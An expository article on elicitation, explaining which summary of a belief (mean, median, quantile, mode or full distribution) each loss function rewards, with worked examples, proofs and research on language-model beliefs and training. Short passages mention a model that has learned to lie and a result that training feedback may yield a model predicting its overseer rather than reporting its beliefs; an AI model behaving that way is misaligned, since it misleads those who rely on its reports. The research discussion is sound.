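# Which summary of its beliefs a training loss pushes a model to report

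## One belief, several possible answers

A loss function scores a prediction against the true outcome, with lower numbers for better predictions. Engineers train machine-learning models by adjusting them to reduce their average loss over many examples, and also use losses to compare finished models. When a model is unsure, the loss function determines the best answer for it to give, which may be the average of the possible values, the middle one, the most likely one, a deliberately high or low one, or the full list with a probability for each. Statisticians call the study of this link between losses and answers elicitation. Most of its theory is older than today's language models, which write text by computing probabilities for what comes next.

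Suppose a customer asks a language model how many weeks a repair will take and wants a single number. The model gives one week a probability of 40%, two weeks 20%, three weeks 10% and ten weeks 30%, because a part may have to come from abroad. The mode, or most probable value, is one week. The median, the value at which the running total of probability passes 50%, is two weeks (the total is 40% after one week and 60% after two). The mean, which weights each value by its probability, is 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.1 weeks. The 75% quantile, the value by which the running total has reached 75%, is ten weeks, since the total is only 70% after three.

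All four numbers are accurate summaries of the same belief, but the best answer depends on the penalty for a miss. The table gives the average penalty for three of them under three common losses, computed with the model's own probabilities.

| Answer | Squared error | Absolute error | Chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week (mode) | 24.9 | 3.1 | **60%** |
| 2 weeks (median) | 19.7 | **2.9** | 80% |
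| 4.1 weeks (mean) | **15.29** | 3.54 | 100% |

The belief is the same in every column, but the best answer differs because of the ten-week case. If the model answers two weeks and the repair takes ten, the squared error is 64, and that one possibility contributes 19.2 of the 19.7 in the table. Moving the answer up towards ten therefore lowers the expected squared error, despite small extra errors elsewhere. The absolute error for the same miss is only 8, and the best answer stays at two. If only an exactly right answer counts, a miss by eight weeks is no worse than a miss by one, so the best answer is the single most likely value. The mean does worst here because the model is certain that the repair will not take 4.1 weeks.

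Other losses move the answer further. If each week of underestimate is three times as bad for a customer as a week of overestimate, the best answer is ten weeks, with an expected loss of 5.9, compared with 7.9 for the median. For percentage errors, the best answer depends on the divisor. It is one week if the error is divided by the actual duration, and ten weeks if it is divided by the predicted duration.

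The choice of loss can reverse a ranking of forecasters. Gneiting (2009) showed this in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* by simulating a volatile asset price over 100,000 days. A "statistician" knew the process behind the price and forecast its true mean each day. An "optimist" forecast 5 every day, and a "pessimist" 0.05. Squared error put the statistician first, with 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But absolute error put the pessimist first, with 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97, and error relative to the forecast put the optimist first, with 0.87 against the statistician's 0.97. The statistician knew more than either rival but lost on these two measures because the mean was the wrong forecast to report for them. Gneiting then added a forecaster with the same knowledge who chose the best report for each loss. That forecaster scored 0.86 on absolute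 error and 0.75 on relative error, and nobody did better on any measure.

These measures are common. In one of the business surveys that Gneiting collected, 52% of respondents used the percentage error. Gneiting advises either telling forecasters the loss in advance or asking for a particular summary, such as the mean, and scoring it with a loss that fits. The customer who asks how long the repair will take hasn't specified a loss or a summary.

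### The terms, in words and in symbols

The *belief distribution* is the set of probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. We write p(y) for the probability of answer y. Here, p(1) = 0.4, p(2) = 0.2, p(3) = 0.1 and p(10) = 0.3.

The *report*, written r, is the model's output. It may be a single value (r = 2), a value with a confidence level, a refusal to answer, or a full set of probabilities.

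The *loss* L(r, y) is a number computed from the report r and the true outcome y. For squared error, L(r, y) = (r − y)². Changing the sign of any loss turns it into a reward, which is higher for better reports.

The *expected loss* is the average loss over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities: E[L(r, Y)] = Σ p(y) L(r, y), where Y is the unknown outcome. Every entry in the table is a sum of this kind.

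A *statistic* T(p) is a summary computed from a distribution p. The mean, for example, is T(p) = Σ y p(y). The term for this in Gneiting and most of the statistical literature is "functional".

A loss *elicits* a statistic if reporting that statistic, and nothing else, gives the lowest expected loss whatever the belief distribution: E[L(T(p), Y)] < E[L(r, Y)] for every p and every r other than T(p). The words "whatever the belief distribution" matter. If the model thought one, two and three weeks equally likely, the mean and the median would both be two, and absolute error would reward a report of the mean. It still elicits the median, because the two come apart for other beliefs. (Some beliefs have more than one median, as when one and two weeks are equally likely and nothing else is possible. Gneiting's definition then counts all of them as correct reports.)

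A statistic T is *elicitable* if some loss L elicits it, meaning that T(p) is always the unique best r under L. The mean and the median are elicitable, for reasons given in the next section, but some familiar summaries are not.

A *strictly proper scoring rule* is a loss on reported probabilities whose expected value is lowest only when the report equals the belief. If p is the belief, q the report, Y the outcome and S the loss, then E[S(p, Y)] < E[S(q, Y)] for every q other than p, with the average taken under p. Suppose the model gives a 60% probability that the repair will last more than a week. The Brier score, which is strictly proper, is the squared distance between the report and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Under this score, reporting 60% has an expected loss of 0.24, against 0.25 for 50% and 0.33 for 90%. The unsquared distance is not strictly proper. It gives an expected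 loss of 0.48 for reporting 60% but only 0.40 for reporting 100%, so the model minimizes its expected loss by reporting a certainty it doesn't have.

A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often events happen: P(Y = 1 | q = c) = c, where q is the stated probability and Y = 1 means that the event occurs. For example, about 40% of the events to which a calibrated model gives a 40% probability occur. Calibration is a property of a model's track record, whereas properness is a property of a loss. A calibrated model can still be uninformative. If 60% of all repairs last more than a week, a model that answers "60%" for every car is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the same answer for a flat tyre as for a broken gearbox.

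### What "belief" can mean for a language model

The four probabilities in the repair example are stipulated. For a real language model, someone has to specify where to find the probabilities, and there is more than one possible place.

The most direct place to read a model's belief is its output, the probabilities it computes for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, do this in a product-review example where a model gives one star 30%, three stars 30% and five stars 40%, so its most likely rating is five and its median rating is three. For statements in general, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, proposed putting the statement to the model as a question and dividing the total probability of all the ways of assenting by the total for assenting and dissenting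 together. If a model is asked whether the repair will take ten weeks, and gives 24% to "yes" and its equivalents, 56% to "no" and its equivalents, and 20% to evasions, its degree of belief is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.56), or 30%. However, a token probability describes how a text is likely to continue, which need not match how likely a statement is to be true. Hofweber and colleagues concede that their formula fails for a model that has learned to lie. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) goes further and argues that neither output probabilities nor a model's stated confidence can yet serve as a reliable guide to its degrees of belief.

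A belief might instead be something inside the network. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for an internal marking of sentences as true or false, or as more or less probable, that the model uses to produce its output. They say this marking should be mostly right about facts the model should have learned, hold steady under rephrasing and logical combination, work the same way across subjects, and influence the output. Such a marking is hard to find. Other researchers had trained a probe, a small separate model that reads the network's internal activity, to tell true sentences from false ones. The probe was right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", so it had not found the model's beliefs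 about those facts.

The remaining option is to infer the belief from behaviour, much as economists do with people. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave a model 16 prompts about the same case, some asking for a probability and others for a bet or a decision, and looked for the one hidden number that best predicts all the responses. The method worked well for the most capable models and poorly for weak ones. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, add the requirement that a model's decisions provide no information about the outcome beyond its stated probability.

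These readings can disagree about the same model. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) points to one such gap, in which a model may imply one rate when it continues a series of outcomes and state another when asked for an estimate. The theory of elicitation does not depend on which reading is right, because it takes p as given and identifies the best report for that p. The reading matters when someone accuses a model of misreporting. A model that gives "1" the highest output probability and writes "1" has faithfully reported the mode of its output distribution. If the same model then advises the customer to rent a car for ten weeks, that advice suggests either a different belief or a strong aversion to underestimates. Experiments, discussed in a later section, are needed to find out how often models' reports and choices conflict in this way.

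### Incentives and training results

The theory describes the report with the lowest expected loss. Its main limit is that it does not guarantee a trained model gives that report.

Part of the gap comes from the word "incentive". An experimenter can pay people according to their Brier score, which gives anyone who wants the money a reason to state their actual probabilities. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a language model cannot collect the payment and may not care about it. Training instead compares the model's output with the true outcome and adjusts the network's internal settings to reduce the loss, whatever the model believes. If a thousand past repairs have descriptions that look identical to the model, and 400 took one week, 200 took two, 100 took three and 300 took ten, the output with the lowest average squared error is 4.1 weeks. Training will push the model towards that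 output whether it represents the four possibilities separately or has learned only the number 4.1. Reporting a mean therefore does not show that the model holds a distribution.

Training may also stop short of the optimum, or be unable to reach it. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give an example using logistic regression, a simple method that fits an S-shaped curve of probabilities. Points of one class are spread evenly between −3 and 1 on a line, and equally many points of the other class between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. A smooth curve cannot reproduce those steps. The curve with the lowest loss is badly calibrated, even though the loss is strictly proper and a flat line at 50%, which logistic regression can also produce, is perfectly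 calibrated.

Błasiok and colleagues also proved that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs would lower a strictly proper loss. For example, if the events it rates at 40% happen 55% of the time, changing every 40% to 55% would lower the loss. They suspect, based on a heuristic argument rather than a proof, that large networks trained on very large datasets make most of these easy corrections on their own, which would explain why many of them are well calibrated.

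In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) directly compared five rewards by training OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to give probabilities for news events, with otherwise the same data and settings. All five rewards are strictly proper, so the same report is best under each, but the resulting forecasters differed. On 965 new questions, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies (the expected calibration error) was 0.110 before training. It fell to 0.043 with a logarithmic reward, but only to 0.095 with a reward that varies mostly for forecasts near 50%. The difference probably comes from how the training compares answers. The model produced eight forecasts for each question, and the algorithm reinforced those that scored above the group's average. How strongly it reinforced them depended on how steeply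 the reward changes around forecasts that are still wrong, and this steepness differs among the five rewards. The main comparison used one model and a single training run per reward, so some of the spread may be chance.

Sometimes models that answer in different ways can all be optimal under the same training loss. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that feedback on a model's behaviour, even if it is always correct during training, cannot guarantee a model that reports its beliefs. Suppose a mechanic checks every answer and is never mistaken during training. A model that reports how long it expects the repair to take then receives the same reward as a model that predicts what the mechanic will say. Their answers start to differ only when the mechanic makes a mistake.

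## Which loss elicits which summary

The statistic that a loss elicits is the report r that minimizes the expected loss. For most common losses, finding it takes a line or two of calculus.

### Means, medians, quantiles and modes

Under squared error the expected loss is Σ p(y)(r − y)². Since the probabilities sum to one, its derivative with respect to r is

2 Σ p(y)(r − y) = 2(r − E[Y]).

This is negative when r is below the mean, zero at the mean and positive above it, so the mean is the only best report. Multiplying out the square shows how much any other report costs:

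E[(r − Y)²] = (r − E[Y])² + Var(Y).

The last term is the variance of the belief, which doesn't depend on the report. In the repair example the median is 2.1 weeks below the mean, so its expected loss is higher by 2.1² = 4.41 (19.7 versus 15.29). The argument holds only if the variance is finite. Otherwise every report has an infinite expected loss, so none is better than another under squared error.

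The graph of absolute error has a corner where the report equals the outcome, so it is easier to consider a small shift. Let F(r) be the probability that the outcome is at or below r, and raise r by a tiny amount δ. The loss grows by δ for every outcome at or below r and shrinks by δ for every outcome above it. The expected loss therefore changes by

δF(r) − δ(1 − F(r)) = δ(2F(r) − 1).

Raising the report lowers the expected loss as long as less than half the probability lies at or below it, which stops being true at the median. An outcome's effect depends only on which side of the report it falls, not on how far away it is. If the worst case in the repair example were fifty weeks instead of ten, the median would still be two weeks, but the mean would rise from 4.1 to 16.1.

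Pinball loss is a tilted version of absolute error. For a chosen α between 0 and 1, the loss is α(y − r) when the outcome is above the report and (1 − α)(r − y) otherwise. The same small shift changes the expected loss by δ(F(r) − α), so the best report is the α-quantile. If the loss per unit is k times as large for underestimates as for overestimates, then α = k/(k + 1). A ratio of three gives the 75% quantile, which explains the ten-week answer in the repair example. Tilting squared error in the same way elicits a less familiar statistic, the expectile, which Newey and Powell introduced in 1987. With the same three-to-one ratio, the expectile in the repair example is 6.3 weeks, because it depends on the size of the misses as well as their direction.

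Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the possible answers are discrete, the expected loss of reporting r is 1 − p(r), so the best report is the mode. This holds whether the mode has a probability of 90%, or 2% when every other answer has 1%. (On a continuous scale every exact value has probability zero, a problem the next section covers.) Some losses of this kind allow a margin. Gneiting mentions a proposal from survival analysis to count a predicted lifetime as right if the true one is between half and double the prediction. The best prediction is then the one with the most probability between half and double its value.

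### Losses that elicit the whole distribution

Suppose a model believes that an event has probability p and reports q. Log loss charges −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, so the expected loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

Its derivative with respect to q is

−p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q)).

The denominator is positive for any q between 0 and 1, so the expected loss falls while q is below p and rises once q is above p. Only q = p minimizes it. If p is 0 or 1, the same argument shows that the best report is still q = p. Log loss is therefore strictly proper for a yes-or-no event.

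For the Brier score the proof needs no calculus, since the expected loss rearranges to

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is zero only when q = p, and the second does not depend on the report.

A model minimizes both its expected Brier score and its expected log loss by reporting the probability it believes, but log loss penalizes overconfidence much more heavily. If a model believes 60% and reports 99%, its expected Brier score rises from 0.24 to 0.39, while its expected log loss rises from 0.67 to 1.85. If it reports 100%, its expected Brier score is only 0.40, but its expected log loss is infinite.

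Both proofs extend to more than two outcomes. The Brier score then adds up the squared gaps over all the outcomes, and the rearrangement above applies to each of them. For log loss, reporting q instead of p raises the expected loss by Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when q and p are identical. Haghtalab, Musco and Waggoner (2019), in *Toward a Characterization of Loss Functions for Distribution Learning*, point out that log loss has the practical advantage of being local, meaning that it depends only on the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. The Brier score requires the probability of every outcome, which nobody can compute when the outcomes are all English sentences up to some length. With three or more outcomes, log loss is the only strictly proper loss that is local, up to scaling and added constants.

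A local loss can easily be improper. For example, a model could be rewarded in proportion to the probability it gave to the actual outcome. For a yes-or-no event, this is equivalent to the unsquared distance described earlier and has the same flaw, since the best report puts all the probability on the likelier outcome. The reward therefore elicits the mode, even though the report has the form of a full distribution.

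These proofs assume that a model can report any distribution. Haghtalab and colleagues show why this assumption matters with a simple model that builds words from three-letter sequences. The target was a list of English words, 12% of it corrupted with French and German. The model they trained on log loss scored 11.25. A second model had a worse log loss, 12.26, but fitted the common English words better. On a different local loss, ln ln(1/q), the second model scored 2.18 and the first 2.22, so the second was better. This loss is not proper in general, but Haghtalab and colleagues proved that it and many other local losses become strictly proper when candidates are limited to calibrated distributions. Under their definition, a calibrated distribution can average the true probabilities within groups of outcomes but cannot distort them in any other way.

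### All the losses for a mean, and all those for a quantile

Squared error is not the only loss that elicits the mean. The others make up the Bregman family. Each member comes from a convex function φ, one whose graph curves upwards like a bowl:

L(r, y) = φ(y) − φ(r) − φ′(r)(y − r).

On a graph of φ with its tangent drawn at the report r, the loss is the height of the curve above the tangent at the actual outcome y. When φ(y) = y², this height is (y − r)².

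The picture also shows why the best report is the mean, m. The curve's average height over the outcomes is E[φ(Y)], whatever the report. The tangent is a straight line, so its average height is its height at m. The expected loss is therefore smallest for the tangent that is highest at m. Every tangent lies on or below the curve, so none can be higher than φ(m) there, and the tangent drawn at m reaches that height.

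One unfamiliar member, which econometricians call QLIKE, applies to positive quantities and comes from φ(y) = −ln y:

L(r, y) = y/r − ln(y/r) − 1.

QLIKE depends only on the ratio of outcome to report. An underestimate by a factor of two gives a loss of 0.31, and an overestimate by a factor of two gives a loss of 0.19. Even so, the expected loss is lowest when the forecaster reports the mean, because its slope is 1/r − m/r², where r is the report and m is the mean, and this is zero only at r = m. Lopsided penalties therefore do not always move the best report away from the mean. Gneiting notes that the econometricians Patton and Sheppard recommend QLIKE for forecasts of market volatility, because statistical tests based on it are better at distinguishing good forecasters from bad ones.

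Leonard Savage proved the converse in 1971. Gneiting's version covers losses that are never negative, are zero when the report equals the outcome, and vary continuously with the report. They must also have a continuous derivative with respect to the report wherever report and outcome differ. If the mean is a best report under such a loss for every belief confined to a bounded range, the loss belongs to the Bregman family. The mean is the *only* best report if φ is strictly convex (with no straight stretches) and both E[Y] and E[φ(Y)] are finite. Savage also showed that squared error is, up to a constant factor, the only member of the family that stays the same when report and outcome are swapped.

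We can prove in a few steps that the family has no other members. A belief with two possible outcomes, a below r and b above it, has mean r for some choice of probabilities. If r is the best report for that belief, the slopes of the loss at r for the two outcomes must cancel when weighted by these probabilities. The errors r − a and r − b cancel under the same weights, so the ratio of slope to error must be the same for a and b. This holds for every such a and b, so the ratio can depend only on r. The slope therefore has the form h(r)(r − y), and integrating it gives the Bregman formula, with h as the second derivative of φ.

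Quantiles have a family of their own, the generalized piecewise linear losses. These apply pinball loss after stretching the scale with a function g that never decreases:

L(r, y) = (1 − α)(g(r) − g(y)) if y ≤ r, and α(g(y) − g(r)) if y > r.

Stretching the scale does not change which outcomes lie below the report, so the probabilities still balance at the α-quantile. Thomson in 1979 and Saerens in 2000 proved conversely that, under the same conditions on the loss as in Savage's theorem, no other loss makes the α-quantile a best report for every belief confined to a bounded range. If g is strictly increasing and E[g(Y)] is finite, only α-quantiles are best reports.

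Setting α = ½ and g(y) = ln y, and doubling the result for convenience, gives |ln r − ln y|, an unfamiliar loss that elicits the median. A forecast of two weeks for a ten-week job incurs the same loss as a forecast of two days for a ten-day job. The loss still elicits the median if g levels off at both ends, like an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, which caps the loss from any miss.

If a yes-or-no event is coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, the mean of the outcome is the probability of yes, so reporting the mean specifies the whole distribution. The Bregman family and the strictly proper scoring rules therefore overlap for such events, and the Brier score and log loss belong to both.

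### Percentage errors and the simulated market

The expected value of the percentage error, |r − y|/y, is

Σ (p(y)/y) |r − y|,

which is absolute error with each probability divided by its outcome. The best report is therefore a median, but of a distribution in which small outcomes count for more.

Suppose a shop has a 30% chance of selling 10 units, a 30% chance of selling 20 and a 40% chance of selling 40. The median is 20 and the mean is 25. Dividing each probability by its outcome gives 0.03, 0.015 and 0.01, which rescale to 55%, 27% and 18%. The median of this new distribution is 10. Reporting 10 gives an expected percentage error of 45%, compared with 50% for reporting 20 and 67.5% for reporting 25. The best forecast by this measure is therefore 10, even though the shop has a 70% chance of selling more.

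Squaring the percentage error doesn't remove the bias. The best report becomes a mean under weights p(y)/y², which is 13.75 here. Dividing by the forecast instead of the outcome has the opposite effect, since it multiplies each probability by its outcome and raises the best report to 40. Gneiting illustrates the practical consequences with a US Census Bureau plan to judge its population estimates against the 2010 census by five measures, including root mean squared error and mean percentage error. No single set of estimates can be designed to minimize both, because the two measures elicit different statistics.

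The same reweighting explains the strange rankings in Gneiting's simulated market, where forecasters who ignored the data beat a statistician who knew the process. The price on day t was Z², with Z drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance that changed from day to day:

σ²(t) = 0.20 Z²(t−1) + 0.75 σ²(t−1) + 0.05.

A large move one day made large moves more likely the next. The statistician reported the mean price, σ²(t). But the price was the square of a normal variable, so it was very skewed, with many small values and a few large ones, and its median was only 0.455σ²(t). Absolute error therefore favoured low forecasts such as the pessimist's. For error relative to the forecast, the best report was 2.366σ²(t), which gave the optimist an advantage.

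Percentage error produced the most extreme results, because on some days the price was almost zero and dividing by it gave enormous errors. The statistician's average error was 258,000 times the actual price, the optimist's about 1.4 million times and the pessimist's 14,000 times. For this process, a smaller positive forecast always has a smaller expected percentage error, so Gneiting's fourth forecaster, who tailored each report to the loss, forecast 0.0000000001 every day. That forecast is useless to anyone trading the asset, but its average error was 1.00, by far the lowest. For squared error or any other Bregman loss, the statistician's forecast was already the best report because it was the mean.

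### Huber loss and hinge loss

The Australian Bureau of Meteorology wanted a score for temperature forecasts that would match how the public reacts to errors. According to Taggart (2021), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, its staff preferred five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C. They also preferred a 9°C error followed by a perfect forecast to an 8°C error followed by a 4°C error, since a 9°C error is hardly more embarrassing than an 8°C one. Absolute error violates the first preference. Squared error violates the second, because its mean is 40.5 for the preferred pair of forecasts and 40 for the other.

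Huber loss satisfies both. It is ½(r − y)² for errors up to a threshold a, and a|r − y| − ½a² for larger ones, so it grows like squared error at first and then like absolute error. With a = 3°C, the average losses are 0.5 and 1.5 in the first comparison, and 11.25 and 13.5 in the second.

The slope of Huber loss is the error, capped at a in either direction. The best report is the value at which these capped errors average zero. This is the mean if the cap is too large ever to apply, and it approaches the median as the cap becomes very small, because then only the direction of each error matters. In the repair example, a cap of three weeks gives a report of about 2.9 weeks, between the median of 2 and the mean of 4.1. The report would stay the same if the ten-week case took fifty weeks.

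The Huber report can fall outside the range between the median and the mean, although textbooks often describe it as a compromise between them. Suppose a forecaster thinks tomorrow will be 4°C colder than today with probability 10%, unchanged with probability 50%, and 1°C warmer with probability 40%. The mean and median changes are both zero. With a cap of 1°C, the large cold error influences the report no more than a 1°C error would, and the best report is a rise of one third of a degree. Taggart gives a similar warning about the tilted versions of the loss.

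Huber loss also belongs to a larger family of losses that share the same best report for a given belief, but Taggart shows that the choice among them can affect which of two imperfect forecasters scores better. Taggart compared two years of meteorologists' next-day forecasts of Sydney's maximum temperature with those from an automated system. Under standard Huber loss, the meteorologists did better by a margin unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0007). Under another loss in the family, which penalizes errors more heavily at high temperatures, the automated system did better, though by a margin that could easily be chance (p = 0.33).

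For classification, the best-known loss that discards information is hinge loss, the standard choice for support vector machines, a type of classifier. The classifier outputs a score s, and the true class y is +1 or −1. Hinge loss is max(0, 1 − ys), so it is zero once the score is on the correct side by at least 1. If class +1 has probability p, the expected loss for scores between −1 and 1 is

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 + s) = 1 + (1 − 2p)s.

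This is a straight line. It slopes down when p is above one half, making s = 1 the best score, and up when p is below one half, making s = −1 the best. Scores outside this range never do better. A belief of 51% and a belief of 99% therefore lead to the same report, and no later calculation can recover the difference. (At exactly 50%, every score from −1 to 1 is equally good.)

Logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−ys)), looks similar on a graph, but its best score preserves the probability. The slope of its expected value is 1/(1 + e^(−s)) − p, which is zero when s = ln(p/(1 − p)). The best score is therefore 0.04 for a belief of 51% and 4.6 for a belief of 99%. Converting the score back with q = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) recovers p, because logistic loss is log loss with the probability written as log-odds.

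### From weather forecasts to a general theory

The theory began in weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), who worked at the US Weather Bureau, worried that scoring systems led forecasters to spend their effort on "hedging" or "playing the system" and so to forecast something other than what they expected. Brier proposed the squared-error score for probabilities as a remedy. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The forecaster's probabilities scored 0.19, while saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42 and saying 20% every time 0.44. (Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so these scores are twice those of today's yes-or-no version.) Brier wrote that a forecaster who tried to beat the system with unjustified certainties would be "fooling nobody but himself". Brier gave the algebra only for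 a forecaster who repeats the same forecast every time, but the general proof is only slightly longer.

Savage's 1971 paper extended the question from probabilities to expected values and identified the whole family of losses that elicit a mean. Gneiting found the formula for this family in a 1911 paper by John Maynard Keynes, who was asking which probability laws make the arithmetic mean of some measurements the most probable true value.

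In 1985 the meteorologists Murphy and Daan argued that forecasters need a directive, such as "forecast the mean", and a score "consistent" with it. In unpublished work the same year, Kent Osband asked which losses elicit any given statistic. The slope argument above for the Bregman family is an instance of what statisticians now call Osband's principle. The principle starts from an expression whose average is zero exactly when the report is correct, such as r − y for the mean. Under mild conditions, the slope of any loss that elicits the statistic is that expression multiplied by a function of the report. Osband also found a condition that every elicitable statistic must satisfy, which rules out several familiar statistics.

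Lambert, Pennock and Shoham introduced the term "elicitable" in 2008. According to *Convex elicitation of continuous properties* (2018), they worked independently of Osband and took a geometric approach that covers both statistics that vary continuously, such as a mean, and those with finitely many values, such as the more likely of two classes. Gneiting then brought these results together for forecasters and people who evaluate forecasts, and added new results on weighted losses and expectiles.

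Engineers widely use losses that change the scale of the data, for example by taking logarithms of skewed quantities. Osband had covered changes of scale in the report alone. *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2026) extended the theory to losses that transform the outcome, or both the outcome and the report. One such loss is (g(r) − g(y))², where g is a reversible change of scale. This is ordinary squared error on the new scale, so the best value there is E[g(Y)], and converting back gives the report g⁻¹(E[g(Y)]). In the repair example, taking logarithms gives the geometric mean, about 2.6 weeks, and taking squares gives 5.7 weeks.

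When a new scale keeps or reverses the order of outcomes, the median still corresponds to the same outcome, because that outcome stays in the middle. Other quantiles also correspond to the same outcomes if the scale keeps the order. If it reverses the order, as when someone predicts speeds instead of durations, the 75% quantile on one scale corresponds to the 25% quantile on the other.

Tyralis and Papacharalampous tested the effect on 8,798 house sales in Melbourne, predicting price from building area. They fitted the same formula to half the data three times, using squared error on the square root of the price, on the price, and on the square of the price. The predicted prices were lowest in the square-root version and highest in the squared version. On the other half of the data, each version had the lowest error of the three under the loss used to fit it. On ordinary squared error, the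 version fitted to prices scored 0.333, compared with 0.336 for square roots and 0.356 for squares.

The theory also helps to explain a finding from hydrology, where models trained on higher powers of river flow predicted high flows better. If flows follow a log-normal distribution, a common assumption for such skewed data, a higher power elicits a higher summary of the same belief. At least part of the improvement may therefore come from reporting a larger number rather than from better knowledge of floods. Tyralis and Papacharalampous conclude that scoring one set of predictions by several competing metrics has no theoretical basis. Gneiting's advice seems better because it allows several metrics as long as they all elicit the statistic the forecaster was asked for.

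The table lists the main losses, with the information about the belief that a reader cannot recover from the best report alone.

| Loss | Statistic it elicits | What the report leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, QLIKE | Mean | The spread, and whether any outcome near the mean is possible |
| Absolute error, absolute error of logarithms | Median | How far the outcomes lie on either side |
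| Pinball loss at level α | α-quantile | How far the outcomes lie beyond it |
| Tilted squared error | Expectile | The share of probability on either side |
| Zero-one loss, discrete answers | Mode | Its probability, and all the alternatives |
| Percentage error (divided by the outcome) | Median after dividing each probability by its outcome | The ordinary median, which is the same or higher |
| Relative error (divided by the forecast) | Median after multiplying each probability by its outcome | The ordinary median, which is the same or lower |
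| Squared error of logarithms | Geometric mean | The ordinary mean, which is the same or higher |
| Huber loss | Value at which capped errors average zero | How extreme the distant outcomes are |
| Hinge loss | Likelier of two classes | How much likelier it is |
| Logistic loss | Probability of each of two classes | Nothing |
| Log loss, Brier score | Full distribution | Nothing |

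## Summaries that no loss can elicit

Someone who wants a model to report a particular statistic has to look for a loss that elicits it, and sometimes none exists. No loss elicits the variance or most other single-number measures of uncertainty.

### The mixture test

Suppose a model doesn't know whether the garage has a spare part in stock. It has one belief about the repair time if the part is there, p₁, and another if it isn't, p₂. If the model gives the first case probability λ, its overall belief is the mixture λp₁ + (1 − λ)p₂. Osband found that if an elicitable statistic has the same value t for p₁ and p₂, it must also have the value t for every such mixture.

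The proof is short. An expected loss is an average, so for any report r

E[L(r, Y)] under the mixture = λ E₁[L(r, Y)] + (1 − λ) E₂[L(r, Y)].

If L elicits the statistic, any report other than t makes both terms on the right larger than t does. So t is the only best report for the mixture, and the mixture's statistic must also equal t.

The variance fails this test. A belief that is certain of one week and a belief that is certain of ten weeks both have a variance of zero, but an even mixture of the two has a variance of 20.25.

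Suppose such a loss works correctly for a model that is certain of the outcome, so that the model's best report is zero. Then L(0, y) is the lowest possible loss for every outcome y, which makes zero the best report for every belief. A model trained on this loss minimizes it by always claiming to be certain. The same argument rules out the standard deviation, the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles, and the entropy, −Σ p(y) ln p(y). It also rules out the probability of the most likely answer, with 100% in place of zero.

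The test applies only to beliefs that the model might hold. If all of those beliefs have mean zero, the variance is the mean of Y², and squared error on Y² elicits it.

Banks run into the problem when they measure risk. Value-at-risk, a common measure, is a quantile of the possible financial losses, and it ignores how bad the losses beyond that quantile are. Conditional value-at-risk, also known as expected shortfall, is the average over the worst cases, such as the worst 20%. Gneiting proved that this tail average fails the mixture test, with a counterexample that also works for repair times:

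- One belief gives one week 80%, two weeks 10% and ten weeks 10%. The worst 20% of cases average six weeks.
- Another gives four weeks 80% and six weeks 20%. The worst 20% again average six weeks.
- In an even mixture, the worst 20% consist of ten weeks (5%), six weeks (10%) and four weeks (5%), and they average 6.5 weeks.

Four-week cases have replaced the two-week cases in the worst fifth. Gneiting suggested that this result might partly explain why researchers had written so much less about evaluating forecasts of the tail average than about evaluating forecasts of quantiles.

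### Asking for two numbers

A loss can elicit the variance if the model reports the mean along with it. The average of Y² is itself a mean, so squared error on the squared outcome elicits it. Adding this to ordinary squared error gives a loss whose best pair of reports is E[Y] and E[Y²]. Since the variance is E[Y²] − E[Y]², the model can report the mean m and the variance v, and the loss becomes

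L(m, v, y) = (m − y)² + (v + m² − y²)².

In the repair example E[Y] is 4.1 and E[Y²] is 32.1, so the best report is a mean of 4.1 and a variance of 32.1 − 16.81 = 15.29. This doesn't contradict the mixture test. The beliefs "certainly one week" and "certainly ten weeks" have the same variance but different means, so the test says nothing about their mixture. (Squaring y² makes the loss very sensitive to extreme outcomes. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, give a version that grows more slowly and works whenever the variance is finite.)

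Joint losses need some care, because a more obvious one gives the model an incentive to report a worse estimate whose error it can predict better. Suppose the model gives an estimate m and a predicted squared error v, and the loss is (m − y)² + (v − (y − m)²)². A delivery will be on time with probability 80% and ten days late with probability 20%, so the mean delay is two days. Reporting two days, with the best v for that estimate, gives an expected loss of 592. Reporting five days gives only 25, because the estimate is then wrong by exactly five days in either case, and the model can predict its squared error perfectly. The expected loss is lowest when the model reports 4.95 days.

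The tail average was harder to handle than the variance because no simple change of variables turns it into a set of means. According to Fissler and Ziegel, Frongillo and Kash had conjectured that, in general, a loss can elicit several summaries together only where such a change exists. Fissler and Ziegel disproved this by showing that a loss can elicit the tail average together with the quantile where the tail begins, as long as the mean is finite and the quantile is unique.

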